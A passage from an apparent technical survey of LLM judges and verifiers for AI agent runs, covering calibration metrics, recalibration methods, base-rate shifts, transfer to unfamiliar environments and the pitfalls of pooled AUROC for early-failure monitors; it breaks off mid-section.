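The share still measures only how consistently the judge reaches a verdict, so a mistake that every analysis repeats gives a confident wrong score.

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, compared this share with two alternatives on judges that reason about which of two answers is better. One was the confidence that the judge stated. The other was a linear probe on the judge's hidden state at the last token, trained with the Brier score to predict whether the verdict was correct. The probe is in effect a small value head on a reasoning judge, so the two designs can be combined. The table gives the ECE:

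| Judge | Test | Stated confidence | Share of ten verdicts | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | PPE Correctness | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| Llama 70B | JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| Llama 70B | RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B | PPE Correctness | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| Qwen 32B | JudgeBench | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| Qwen 32B | RewardBench | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

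The probe was trained on data like PPE Correctness, and the other two tests were new to it. It was much better calibrated on the first two tests, using about a tenth of the compute needed for ten samples. On RewardBench, where the judges were right more often, its estimates were too low, and it was the worst calibrated of the three. Radharapu and colleagues call the probe conservative. It could also be described as having learned how often these judges are right on harder questions.

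The probe learned from thousands of labelled verdicts, while the stated confidence and the share of verdicts came unadjusted from the judge. Much of the probe's lead may come from the labels, and a simple correction of the stated confidence using the same labels might have closed part of the gap.

The result is also compatible with the success of agreement in the image experiments, because the two studies measured different things. Agreement among samples can rank right answers above wrong ones and still greatly overstate the probability that an answer is right.

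### Percentages and grades from prompted judges

Asking for a percentage avoids the problem of the final token, since the model can write "70%" after any amount of reasoning. Without training, the percentages are usually much too high. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave reviewing agents 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro with a finished patch for each. The reviewer could read the project's files but could not run the tests, and it used the same model as the agent that had written the patch:

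| Model | Average stated chance | Actual success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, at about twice the cost per task. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line patch that added a field to a search an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer found that a later function would drop the field and gave the patch 25%, and the patch failed.

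This kind of prompt can help by lowering every estimate, which improves calibration whenever the estimates are too high, or by lowering the estimates for failed patches in particular. GPT's estimates for good and failed patches fell by almost the same amount (0.11 and 0.12), so the prompt only lowered its estimates overall. Claude's fell by 0.08 for good patches and 0.16 for failed ones, and its AUROC rose to 0.64, although with 100 tasks that difference could be due to chance.

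Many teams use grades instead of percentages. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) compared such grades with task success for 25 configurations of customer-service agents on Tau2-Bench. Claude Opus 4.8 read each conversation, including the agent's tool calls, and graded it from 1 to 7. The success rate almost always rose with the grade (rank correlation 0.96 across the seven grades). In a second set, which included deliberately impaired agents, runs graded 4 or 5 succeeded less often than runs graded 3. Those two groups held only 54 and 60 runs, so the dip may be noise. *GAUGE* treats the grades as a ranking, not as probabilities.

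The same grade also means different things from different judges. GPT-5.5 graded about 0.8 points lower than Claude Opus 4.8. The gap was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for others, which suggests that at least one judge favours its own model family. A table that converts grades into success rates would therefore apply to only one judge, and perhaps to only some of the agents it grades.

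The information the judge sees matters even more. A second version of the judge saw the conversation without the tool calls or the task and graded how satisfied a customer would feel. Its AUROC was 0.49, which is about chance. Three human raters did no better, as 57.5% of the conversations they rated as satisfying had failed, compared with 57.3% of all the conversations they read. Since such ratings don't separate successes from failures, a calibrated forecast based on them would have to give every run the base rate.

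### Why the Brier reward favours the true probability

Training can teach a model to state better percentages, provided that the reward is highest for an honest one. Suppose a run succeeds with probability p and the agent states c. The Brier reward is 1 − (c − Y)². It equals 1 − (1 − c)² if the run succeeds and 1 − c² if it fails, so the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p)[1 − c²]
= 1 − p + 2pc − c²
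= 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)².

The agent can change only the last term, which is zero when c = p and lowers the reward otherwise. If a run has a 30% chance of success, stating 0.3 gives an average reward of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for stating 0 and 0.43 for stating 0.9.

If the penalty is instead the absolute difference |c − Y|, the expected reward is 1 − p − (1 − 2p)c. This is linear in c, so the best answer is always 0 or 1. For the same run, with a 30% chance of success, stating 0 gives an expected reward of 0.70, while stating the honest 0.3 gives 0.58.

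Rewarding correct verdicts also pushes a verifier towards giving the same verdict every time it analyses a run. Hu and Chong gave their verifier +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. If a run has probability p of success and a share a of the verifier's analyses end in YES, the expected reward is (2p − 1)(2a − 1). On runs with a 70% chance of success, a verifier that approves 70% of the time averages 0.16, while one that always approves averages 0.40. A penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model limits this effect, but the verifier's ten verdicts may still agree far more than the evidence justifies.

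### An agent trained to forecast its own success

GenAC used the Brier reward to train critics to forecast another model's success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) applied the same reward to an agent forecasting its own success. At each step, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model chose an action and then wrote a number from 0 to 100 for the chance that the whole episode would succeed. It wrote no analysis, so the experiment tests stated percentages and not reasoning.

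In the first experiment, the model learned from recorded runs in three text environments: ALFWorld, the puzzle game TextWorld, and WebShop. Each step carried the outcome of its run as the label. The reward gave a weight of 0.5 to matching the recorded action, 0.3 to the Brier term and 0.2 to using the right format. The table shows AUROC over all steps:

| Environment | Confidence, untrained | Confidence, trained | Step number and output length only | Trained confidence, after removing both |
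|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

Before training, the stated confidence predicted success about as well as chance. After training, it scored between 0.68 and 0.85. The 10% of steps with the highest confidence succeeded about 4.3 times as often as average. But a baseline that used only the step number and output length did better in two of the three environments.

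The baseline works because successful runs stop when the agent reaches its goal, while failing runs continue to the step limit. Late steps therefore come mostly from failures. In the later ALFWorld experiment, 20% of episodes succeeded, but they supplied only 5.7% of the steps. After Hathidara controlled for step number and length, the trained confidence still had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81, so the agent had learned more than how far along the run was. The WebShop figures are based on about 20 successful steps.

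The untrained agent's average uncertainty about its next token takes even less compute to obtain. It predicted success on ALFWorld with an AUROC of 0.741, which is better than the trained confidence. It did somewhat worse than the trained confidence on the other two environments, with AUROCs of 0.667 and 0.806. This signal became much less useful after training, when the agent was more certain of nearly every token.

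Hathidara also tried six forms of the calibration reward on WebShop. All gave an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.88, including the plain distance, which rewards answers of 0 or 1. The choice of form may still affect calibration, because AUROC does not measure whether a reward has pushed the scores toward 0 or 1.

The training algorithm made a larger difference. With the reward held fixed, two runs of GRPO, which compares each attempt with the average of its group, scored 0.613 and 0.676. Two runs of RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others, scored 0.801 and 0.876. A third arm, labelled "PPO, value critic", scored exactly 0.500 both times.

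That last result concerns a training method. The value head in this arm only supplied a baseline for training the model that wrote the percentages. The head started untrained and gave very noisy feedback for about the first 15 updates, and the model stopped writing percentages that the program could read. The program counted each missing percentage as 0.5, so every pair of steps tied. Hathidara did not test a value head as a forecaster, so the result does not show that scalar critics fail at forecasting.

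In the second experiment, the agent learned from its own live attempts at ALFWorld tasks, with four variants of the reward. The ECE fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, and the Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. Task success stayed at about 20%. A control agent rewarded only for correct format had an ECE of 0.429.

Hathidara points out that much of this improvement came from learning the base rate. The average stated confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, while only 4.6% to 5.7% of steps, depending on the agent, belonged to successful runs. A constant forecast at that rate would have a Brier score of 0.044 to 0.054, the same range as the trained agents' scores over all steps.

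The first three steps of each run are more informative, because step number hardly helps there. AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. The Brier score fell from 0.229 to between 0.137 and 0.157, slightly better than a constant forecast, which scored 0.151 to 0.162. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

The reward also explains part of the remaining error. Two of the variants added a bonus of 0.4c(1 − c) to keep the agent's confidence away from 0 and 1. With the plain Brier reward, this bonus moves the confidence that maximizes expected reward from p to (p + 0.2)/1.4, so an agent with no chance of success does best by stating 14%. The two agents trained with this bonus had average confidences of about 0.16 and ECEs of about 0.115. The other two had a bonus for differing from the group's average confidence,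 which does not pull confidence towards 0.5. Their ECEs were about 0.05.

The agent mainly learned which tasks it would fail. Before training, its most likely first forecast was exactly 50% on each of 64 tasks. Afterwards, it could tell easier tasks from harder ones at the first step. Within-task AUROC over the first three steps did not reliably improve. It was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 afterwards, and no variant met the criterion Hathidara had set in advance. Live training on TextWorld produced a measurable within-task gain, but only from 0.48 to 0.51, and the format-only control reached 0.52.

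### Recalibration on held-out runs

A developer can correct a judge's scores without retraining it by fitting a function from the score to the success rate. This requires labelled runs that the judge did not train on, because its scores tend to be too confident on runs it has seen.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by a single number T. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and 0.1 becomes 0.25. This corrects scores that are too extreme, but it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it cannot help much if a judge's scores are too high across the whole range.

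Platt scaling adds a constant:

s′ = σ(a·r + b),

where r is the judge's raw score or log-odds, and a and b come from the labelled runs. Suppose that runs scored 0.9 succeed 60% of the time and runs scored 0.6 succeed 20% of the time. In both cases the judge's odds are six times too high (9 instead of 1.5, and 1.5 instead of 0.25). Setting a = 1 and b = −log 6 corrects both scores exactly, while no temperature could bring the 0.6 below one half.

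Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of success. If 50% of runs scoring around 0.6 succeed, but only 40% of an equal number scoring around 0.7 do, it merges the two groups and gives both a 45% chance of success. It can fit any rising curve, but it needs more labelled runs than the other two methods and turns some distinct scores into ties.

All three methods use only the score and the outcome, so they work for a value head, a ranking head or a stated percentage. They cannot add information to the score. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, Platt scaling reduced the ECE of GPT-5.2-Codex's percentages from 0.42 to 0.01, but the AUROC remained at 0.58. The true ECE may be higher than 0.01, because a success rate measured on 100 runs is uncertain by about 0.05.

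Recalibration can still help a lot when a judge gives only YES or NO. Runs succeeded 82% of the time when the verifier by Hu and Chong answered YES and 31% of the time when it answered NO. If its verdicts are read as probabilities of 1 and 0, their Brier score is 0.219, hardly better than the 0.224 of a constant forecast. Reading them as 0.82 and 0.31 instead lowers the score to 0.167, solely because the verdicts are no longer treated as certain.

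Expected calibration error (ECE) measured before recalibration is a poor basis for choosing between a scalar critic and a reasoning verifier, because the critic has usually learned from labelled outcomes and a prompted verifier has not. A fair test would recalibrate both on the same labelled runs and then compare their Brier scores on new ones.

A correction can also fail on new kinds of data. Bodhwani and colleagues adjusted a judge's grades for the type of customer in each conversation, which raised the rank correlation with true success from 0.71 to 0.80. On customer types they had left out when fitting the adjustment, the correlation was 0.68, lower than with no adjustment.

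### When the base rate changes

The most predictable way for a calibrated score to go wrong is a change in how often the agent succeeds. Take a verifier that recognises 85% of successes and 64% of failures, as Hu and Chong's did. If a share b of runs succeed, then by Bayes' rule the chance that a run with a YES verdict has succeeded is

P(success | YES) = 0.85b / (0.85b + 0.36(1 − b)),

where 0.36 is the share of failures that it wrongly approves. The verdicts then mean the following:

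| Share of runs that succeed | Chance of success after YES | Chance of success after NO |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 68% |
| 66% | 82% | 31% |
| 30% | 50% | 9% |
| 10% | 21% | 3% |

When 66% of runs succeed, a YES is right 82% of the time, just enough to meet a threshold of 80%. On harder tasks, where 30% of runs succeed, the same verifier's YES is right only about half the time, although it recognises successes and failures just as well as before. On very easy tasks, even a run the verifier marks NO has probably succeeded.

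If nothing but the base rate has changed, the correction is simple. One multiplies the odds behind every score by

[b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)],

where b is the old success rate and b′ the new one. Going from 66% to 30% multiplies the odds by 0.22, which turns 0.82 into 0.50. This requires an estimate of the new success rate but no new labels for fitting a whole curve.

The recognition rates often change too. Hu and Chong's test runs came from three collections with almost the same success rate, between 65% and 68%. A YES was right 87% of the time on SWE-rebench, 82% on SWE-smith and 75% on R2E-Gym. Adjusting for the base rate could not remove those differences.

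Both kinds of change seem to have affected the results of the customer-service study. In one pool, 40% of all runs failed, as did 20% of the runs that Claude Opus 4.8 graded 5 or higher. In the sample that the human raters also read, 57% of all runs failed, as did 48% of those graded 5 or higher. The higher base rate alone would raise the 20% to about 33%. The rest of the increase must come from differences in the runs themselves or from chance, which is possible because only 63 runs in the second sample had such high grades. Thresholds with guaranteed error rates also depend on labelled runs that resemble future runs.

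## How judges fare on unfamiliar trajectories

Developers often apply a judge to runs unlike any in its training data. The task domain may be new, as when a judge trained on code repairs has to assess a flight booking. The environment or tool format may be new, so that the record contains screenshots and taps instead of shell commands. The runs may come from a different agent, with its own habits and mistakes. They may also come from real use, where people change their minds halfway and there are no hidden tests, as there are in a benchmark, to check whether the work succeeded.

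Most studies change several of these things at once, and the base rate usually changes too.

### From benchmarks to real use

The most direct test of a move to real use comes from the developers of OpenHands, the coding-agent framework. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, collected 38,241 conversations between users and the agent. They cut these into about 152,000 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent reports that it has finished. Such work rarely comes with tests, so the team used two substitutes for a success label. One is whether the project merged the pull request (the proposed set of changes) that the segment contributed to. The other is code survival:

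survival = (lines from the segment that remain in the merged code) / (lines the segment added or changed).

If a segment writes 40 lines and 30 remain, its survival is 0.75. Only 4% of segments have a survival label and 6% have a merge label, because the team had to trace each segment to a particular commit or pull request.

The team also wanted to learn from the unlabelled segments, so it had OpenAI's o3 mark every segment for 24 features. Thirteen describe the agent's behaviour, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests or repeating a failed action. Nine describe the user's next message, such as a correction or a request to undo the work, and two concern infrastructure faults. The team did not give o3 the merge result or the survival figure.

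The critic is a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and an output head that predicts success and the 24 features together. It writes no analysis, so it is a scalar critic with extra outputs. The team compared versions trained with and without the features, and a version trained only on 4,238 benchmark runs from SWE-Gym. The table gives AUROC on held-out real segments:

| Training | Predicting merging | Predicting survival |
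|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs only | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Real segments, outcome only | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Real segments, outcome and 24 features | 0.58 | 0.69 |

After training only on benchmarks, the critic predicted real outcomes no better than chance. This doesn't prove that it misjudged the real sessions, because both the runs and the labels had changed. The critic had learned to predict whether tests pass, but the team then evaluated it on whether code was merged and survived. Good code can disappear because the user changes direction, a bug can survive because nobody notices it, and METR found that maintainers reject many patches that pass the tests. A judge that predicted test results perfectly could therefore have a low AUROC on survival. Separating the effect of the new labels from that of the new runs would require tests for some of the real segments.

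The benchmark-only critic was also poor at judging SWE-bench attempts, the task it was trained for. Its AUROC was 0.59, while SWE-RM reached 0.75 to 0.78 on other agents' attempts. On 148 problems with both successful and failed attempts, the attempt it picked out of eight succeeded 45.6% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random pick. A stronger benchmark-trained verifier might have transferred better.

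It is also unclear how much the 24 features contributed to the 0.69. The team combined them with the survival label in three ways. Counting a segment as a success only if every line survived gave 0.69, requiring at least half to survive gave 0.54, and predicting the exact share that survived gave 0.51. The critic scored 0.65 without the features, and adding them lowered the AUROC for predicting merging. With 1,083 test segments, sampling error is about 0.02, so part of the 0.04 gain may come from picking the best of three versions.

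OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an AUROC of 0.69 for survival, against 0.58 for merging, as evidence that survival is the better training signal. But the two critics were predicting different outcomes, and without the features the two labels gave almost the same AUROC.

The signs of failure also seem to differ between benchmarks and real use. On benchmarks, runs with an incomplete implementation or too little testing succeeded 15 to 21 percentage points less often than other runs. In real sessions, most of these differences were smaller and less certain. Even the best critic only weakly separates successes from failures in real sessions. At the threshold used for its reported precision and recall, it accepted 87% of the successful segments and about two-thirds of the others.

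### The same critic with two agents

Wang and colleagues also had their critics choose among four SWE-bench attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and among four by Claude Opus 4.5 in the same framework. The figures are the gain over a random choice, in percentage points, on problems with mixed results:

| Critic | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs only | +3.9 | −8.8 |
| Real segments, outcome only | +7.0 | −8.1 |
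| With features, every line survived | +3.9 | +2.6 |
| With features, at least half survived | +1.8 | −1.2 |
| With features, exact share | +1.8 | +0.4 |

The team concludes that the features make a critic less dependent on one agent's habits. The results fit this conclusion, but at most 148 problems per agent had mixed results, so each figure is uncertain by at least about four points. The two large losses on Opus are probably real, but none of the gains on Opus is clearly different from zero, so the features may have prevented losses without producing much gain.

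When the critics chose from all eight attempts by both agents, the best version with features picked a successful one 73.8% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the outcome-only critic. The version that predicted the exact share did so only 45.6% of the time, so a small change in how the critic uses its labels can matter more than the features.

In another test, the system accepted the first attempt that scored above 0.5 and otherwise tried again, up to eight times. With the best critic, it gained 17.7 points over a random choice and needed 1.35 attempts on average. The benchmark-only critic gained 12.9 points in the same test, although its picks among eight attempts were worse than random. The best critic's gain is therefore weak evidence that its scores distinguished successful attempts from failed ones.

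### Prompted judges across environments

A prompted judge has no task-specific training data to overfit. It is also hard to say which trajectories are unfamiliar to such a judge, because its general training may have covered the websites, the software or even the benchmark. Researchers can still test whether it performs equally well across settings.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of 12 judges with expert labels for 1,302 runs by four web agents on five benchmarks. No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each one approved had failed. The best, GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1% (the share of successful runs it approved). Its precision ranged from 63.0% on WorkArena++, a set of multi-step office tasks, to 94.6% on WorkArena, whose tasks are simpler.

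Some of this variation comes from base rates, meaning the share of runs that succeeded. GPT-4o's precision was 63.0% on WorkArena++ and 70.2% on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. Yet the success rates in the paper imply that it wrongly approved only about 6% of the failed runs on WorkArena++, compared with about 23% on WebArena. Its precision was still lower on WorkArena++ because only about 15% of the runs there had succeeded, compared with 38% on WebArena.

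The same effect appears in newer results. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, prompted Gemini 3 Flash to judge runs in three environments. The share of successful runs in the table follows from their other figures:

| Environment | Runs that succeeded | Precision | Recall | Failures wrongly approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 42% | 79.3% | 69.7% | 15.4% |
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 45% | 68.2% | 75.0% | 27.9% |
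| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24% | 42.9% | 60.0% | 24.8% |

Precision on ScienceBoard was very low largely because few of its runs succeeded. If 45% had succeeded, as on OSWorld, and the judge had accepted successful and failed runs at the same rates, its precision would have been 66%, close to OSWorld's 68%. The judge's main weakness on scientific software was recall, since it missed 40% of the successes. Some of those misses may be errors in the labels, which came from each benchmark's official checking program. In the study by Lù and colleagues, such programs rejected 44% of the runs that experts considered successful, for instance because an agent gave the right answer in a full sentence.

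In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by having people label 1,019 new runs on websites, phones, Ubuntu and Windows. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate of 27 prompted judges, recognising 91% of successes and 89% of failures. Qwen3-VL-30B recognised nearly all the successes but only 46% of the failures. On 284 hard cases, most of which the human labellers had disagreed about, Opus fell to 70% on both measures and the Qwen model recognised only 1.5% of the failures. Within that set, Windows runs were the hardest to judge and phone runs the easiest. Judges accept failed runs partly because they can credit an agent's own claim of success.

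Whether judges mostly reject successes or approve failures also depends on the model. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, tested 30 combinations of prompting method and model on 931 human-labelled phone runs and found accuracies from 76% to 91%. They then looked at runs that at least four of five methods judged wrongly. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 such runs were successes that the judges had rejected. With a Qwen model, 71 of 78 were failures that the judges had approved.

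A prompted judge chosen on some benchmarks can at least be used on similar ones. The best of the 30 judges on five phone benchmarks was, on average, 2.2 points less accurate on a sixth than the best judge there. All six benchmarks use Android, so this result covers new tasks and apps but not a new kind of environment. Judges are harder to study in real use, where there are fewer labels. *Catching One in Five* (2026) documents blind spots of prompted judges on agents that handle customers' transactions in production, so avoiding task-specific training doesn't make a judge reliable there.

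### Judges trained in one setting and tested in another

WebJudge judges web agents by listing a task's key requirements, selecting relevant screenshots and then giving a verdict. Its developers also released a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on web runs. On the phone runs, Wang, Gu and colleagues measured an accuracy of 87.6% for WebJudge with GPT-5-mini and 76.3% for the fine-tuned model, which scored below all 30 prompted judges. The reported precision implies that the fine-tuned model approved about 42% of the failed runs. Its web training may have transferred badly to phones, but its small size could also explain the result, and the study did not test the model without that training.

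After comparing prompted judges, Sun, Cheng and colleagues trained OS-Shepherd by fine-tuning Qwen3.5 models on about 97,000 judgments with written reasoning. The runs came from websites, phones and three desktop systems, with agents from five model families. Strong prompted judges labelled the runs, and the team kept only those on which nearly all the judges agreed. On the human-labelled runs, training the 9-billion-parameter model raised the share of failures it recognised from 60% to 86% but lowered the share of successes it recognised from 99% to 87%. The average of the two rates rose from 79% to 86%.

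The team then tested the model on OSWorld, AndroidWorld and WebArena, none of which had supplied training tasks. It again caught more failures than general Qwen judges and recognised somewhat fewer successes, but the average of the two rates hardly changed. Here the training had mostly made the judge stricter. That helps when a judge approves too many runs, but raising the threshold for success can have a similar effect if the judge gives a graded score.

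*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) gives an extreme example of how the share of failures caught can mislead. Mohammadi inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk and showed a 14-billion-parameter judge only the customer's request and the final reply. For four types of fault, the reply was the same as in the correct run. The judge still flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty runs, but it flagged the correct originals just as often.

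In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test on a new task domain by leaving one domain out of training. They started with good runs in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web navigation and embodied tasks, where an agent acts in a simulated physical world. A language model then inserted an error at a chosen step and wrote the rest of the run to follow from it. The errors included wrong actions, needless detours and continuing after the task was finished or had become impossible. The verifier, a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, classifies a run as normal or not and then identifies the step with the error, without writing an analysis first.

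The table gives results on the embodied tasks. F1 combines precision and recall, and an error counts as located only if the verifier gives the right step and describes the error roughly correctly:

| Training | Detecting an error (F1) | Locating it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9 | 11.5% |
| The four other domains | 83.1 | 38.3% |
| All five domains | 83.8 | 52.5% |

Detection transferred almost completely, and about two-thirds of the improvement in locating errors carried over. The way the team made its data could explain some of this. The normal runs are originals, while a language model rewrote part of every faulty one. A verifier that learned to recognize the rewritten text would do well even in domains it had never seen, but would lose that advantage on an agent's natural mistakes. A faulty label also doesn't always mean the run failed, because a run with a needless detour counts as faulty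 even if it reaches the goal.

### A verifier that helped only after fine-tuning

*Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that do household tasks in simulation. At each step the agent proposed 16 actions, a reasoning verifier wrote five analyses of each one, and the agent carried out the action with the most approvals. The verifier judged single actions, not whole runs. It started from the same base model as the agent, and the team tested it with and without fine-tuning. For the fine-tuning, o3 wrote failed versions of successful runs and explained what was wrong with each action.

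| Agent and benchmark | No verifier | Untrained verifier | Fine-tuned verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B on LangR | 65% | 64% | 71% |
| Qwen 3B on EB-ALFRED | 44% | 44% | 49% |
| Gemma 4B on EB-ALFRED | 48% | 48% | 51% |

The LangR test tasks differ from the training tasks in wording ("a yellow curved fruit" instead of a banana) or in structure (three objects to move instead of two). The fine-tuned verifier raised the agent's success rate from 64% to 82% on one set of rearrangement tasks, but made no difference on tasks with new objects, where the agent already succeeded 97% of the time.

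Both versions of the verifier wrote analyses, so writing an analysis was not enough on its own to help a model of this size. The experiment can't show whether the analysis was necessary, because the team did not fine-tune a version that answered without one.

The fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter verifier also helped agents it had never trained with. It raised the success rate of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen agent on EB-ALFRED from 30% to 38%, and that of a 38-billion-parameter InternVL agent from 24% to 35%. Only the agents were new in this test, since the verifier had trained on similar tasks in the same simulator. The large agents had no such training, which may be the main reason the verifier helped them. The small trained agent beat both of them on its own, with 44%.

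### Reasoning, pretraining or varied data

The evidence that reasoning helps judges on unfamiliar trajectories is limited. Liu and colleagues' verifier transferred to a new domain without writing an analysis, and writing analyses did not help the untrained household verifier. In the *OSReward* tests, letting a judge think longer raised scores by a few points for the weakest models and hardly at all for the strongest. GenAC's reasoning critic extended its lead on most unfamiliar problem sets, but its prompt also described the solver, which may account for some of the gain.

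Broad pretraining has more support. Among the four better prompting methods in the phone study, the choice of model explained 49% of the variation in accuracy and the choice of method explained 11%. The general model's lead on RoboRewardBench also supports it, though the same caveats about its size and repeated evaluations apply.

A stronger general model does not always make a judge much more accurate. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures agreement between judges and people with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Its own judge, the Universal Verifier, scored 0.64 on one set of runs and 0.58 on another, while WebJudge scored 0.44 and 0.26. Switching WebJudge to the newer GPT-5.2 improved its scores only modestly. In *OSReward*, general Qwen judges of every size from 30 to 397 billion parameters judged too many failed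 runs successful, while the trained 9-billion-parameter model did not.

Training on relevant failures therefore seems to matter most for small judges, at least for setting how strict they are. The failures may also need to be varied, but this is less certain. Mixing runs by different agents raised SWE-RM's AUROC by about 0.02. OS-Shepherd and Liu and colleagues' verifier were both trained on several domains, but neither project compared varied and uniform training data of the same size on a domain new to both versions. More data did not always help. The F1 score of Liu and colleagues' verifier across all domains fell from 85.3 with 50,000 training runs to 81.8 with 60,000.

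None of these studies trains a value head, a one-token verifier and a reasoning verifier on the same agent runs and then tests all three in a new setting. The OpenHands critic did badly on real segments after training only on benchmarks, but nobody tested a reasoning verifier on the same segments. It could have failed too, particularly if the change of label was the main problem.

### Whether a score warns that a run is unfamiliar

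A scalar critic has no built-in way to indicate that a run is unlike anything in its training data. With a linear value head, the score depends on the hidden state h only through the weighted sum u · h, so a familiar run and a very unusual one can both score 0.9 if their hidden states give the same sum.

One-token verifiers rescale the probabilities of YES and NO to sum to one, which hides how much probability the model gave to other tokens. Probabilities of 0.6 for YES and 0.2 for NO give a score of 0.75, and so do 0.03 and 0.01. In the second case, the model put 96% of its probability on other tokens, which might mean the score is unreliable. But training pushes the probability of other tokens towards zero, so it may stay small even on unfamiliar runs.

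A reasoning verifier can write that it doesn't recognise an app or cannot see whether a file was saved, but its final answer omits this if it can only be success or failure. The verifier may also fail to notice the problem. In nine of the 48 phone runs that most GPT-5-mini judges got wrong, the app had ended in a valid state that the judges did not recognise as success.

Disagreement between judges is also an unreliable sign that a run is hard or unusual. The best judges in *OSReward* tended to make mistakes on the same hard runs, and a majority vote of three was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone. Rerunning a single judge on identical input, with some randomness, changed 6% to 9% of its verdicts, so a changed verdict doesn't necessarily mean the run is unusual.

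Judges do better when they can abstain, at least when they can also look for evidence. VeriCUA writes a checklist for the task, inspects the device's screens and files, and marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown. If a required item stays unknown and none is unmet, it gives no verdict. On AndroidWorld it decided 82% of the runs and was right on 95.1% of those, while the ordinary prompted judge decided every run and was right on 78.4%. On OSWorld it decided 78% and was right on 88.7% of those, compared with 73.4% for the ordinary judge. Some of this gain comes from the extra evidence, but any judge that can skip difficult runs will look more accurate on the rest.

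The OSWorld figures imply that about half of the runs without a verdict had succeeded, so the verifier did abstain on runs it could not judge. However, it abstains because evidence is missing, not because of unfamiliarity in itself. If it misreads an unfamiliar screen as proof that a requirement is met, it will still approve the run.

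## Judging a run before it ends and deciding when to hand over

To warn of a failure in time, a judge has to assess a run from only the steps taken so far. Many published monitors have high AUROCs on this task, between 0.85 and 0.94, but those figures pool runs from many tasks, so they may mostly reflect how well the monitors tell hard tasks from easy ones.

### Hard tasks and bad runs

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give an example with two Django problems from SWE-bench Verified. The same agent attempted each problem ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor ignores the runs and gives every attempt the success rate of its problem, 0.9 or 0.1. The ten successes and ten failures form 100 success-failure pairs. The predictor ranks the success higher in the 81 pairs where the success comes from the easier problem and the failure from the harder one. It gives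 equal scores in the 18 pairs where both runs come from the same problem, and it ranks the failure higher in the remaining pair. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, although on either problem alone it is at chance (0.5).

Pooled AUROC is a weighted average of the two kinds of comparison:

A_pool = w · A_within + (1 − w) · A_cross,

where w is the share of pairs in which the same agent attempted the same task, A_within is the AUROC over those pairs, and A_cross is the AUROC over all the others. In the example, w is 0.18, A_within is 0.5 and A_cross is 81/82.

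As the number of tasks grows, w shrinks towards zero. It was at most 0.00068 in the study's main datasets. At that weight, improving A_within from chance to perfect with A_cross unchanged would raise pooled AUROC by only 0.0003. Pooled AUROC is therefore almost no use for measuring whether a judge can tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

### Repeated attempts at the same task

Measuring A_within requires agents that attempted the same task several times, succeeding in some runs and failing in others. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used four public collections of such runs. The first three rows below are for simple classifiers that use features from the early part of each run, such as message lengths, error words and repeated actions. The last row gives the average for linear probes on the agent's hidden states.

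| Collection | Runs | Acting models | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 80,036 | Three Llama 3 models | 0.64–0.75 | 0.52–0.65 |
| SWE-rebench (coding) | 67,074 | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 0.66–0.67 | 0.49–0.50 |
| LiveClawBench (assistant tasks) | 6,834 | 17 models | 0.73–0.75 | 0.50–0.54 |
| Latent Programming Horizons (coding) | 10,000 | Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B | – | 0.51 |

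The SWE-agent runs show the signal growing as the run goes on:

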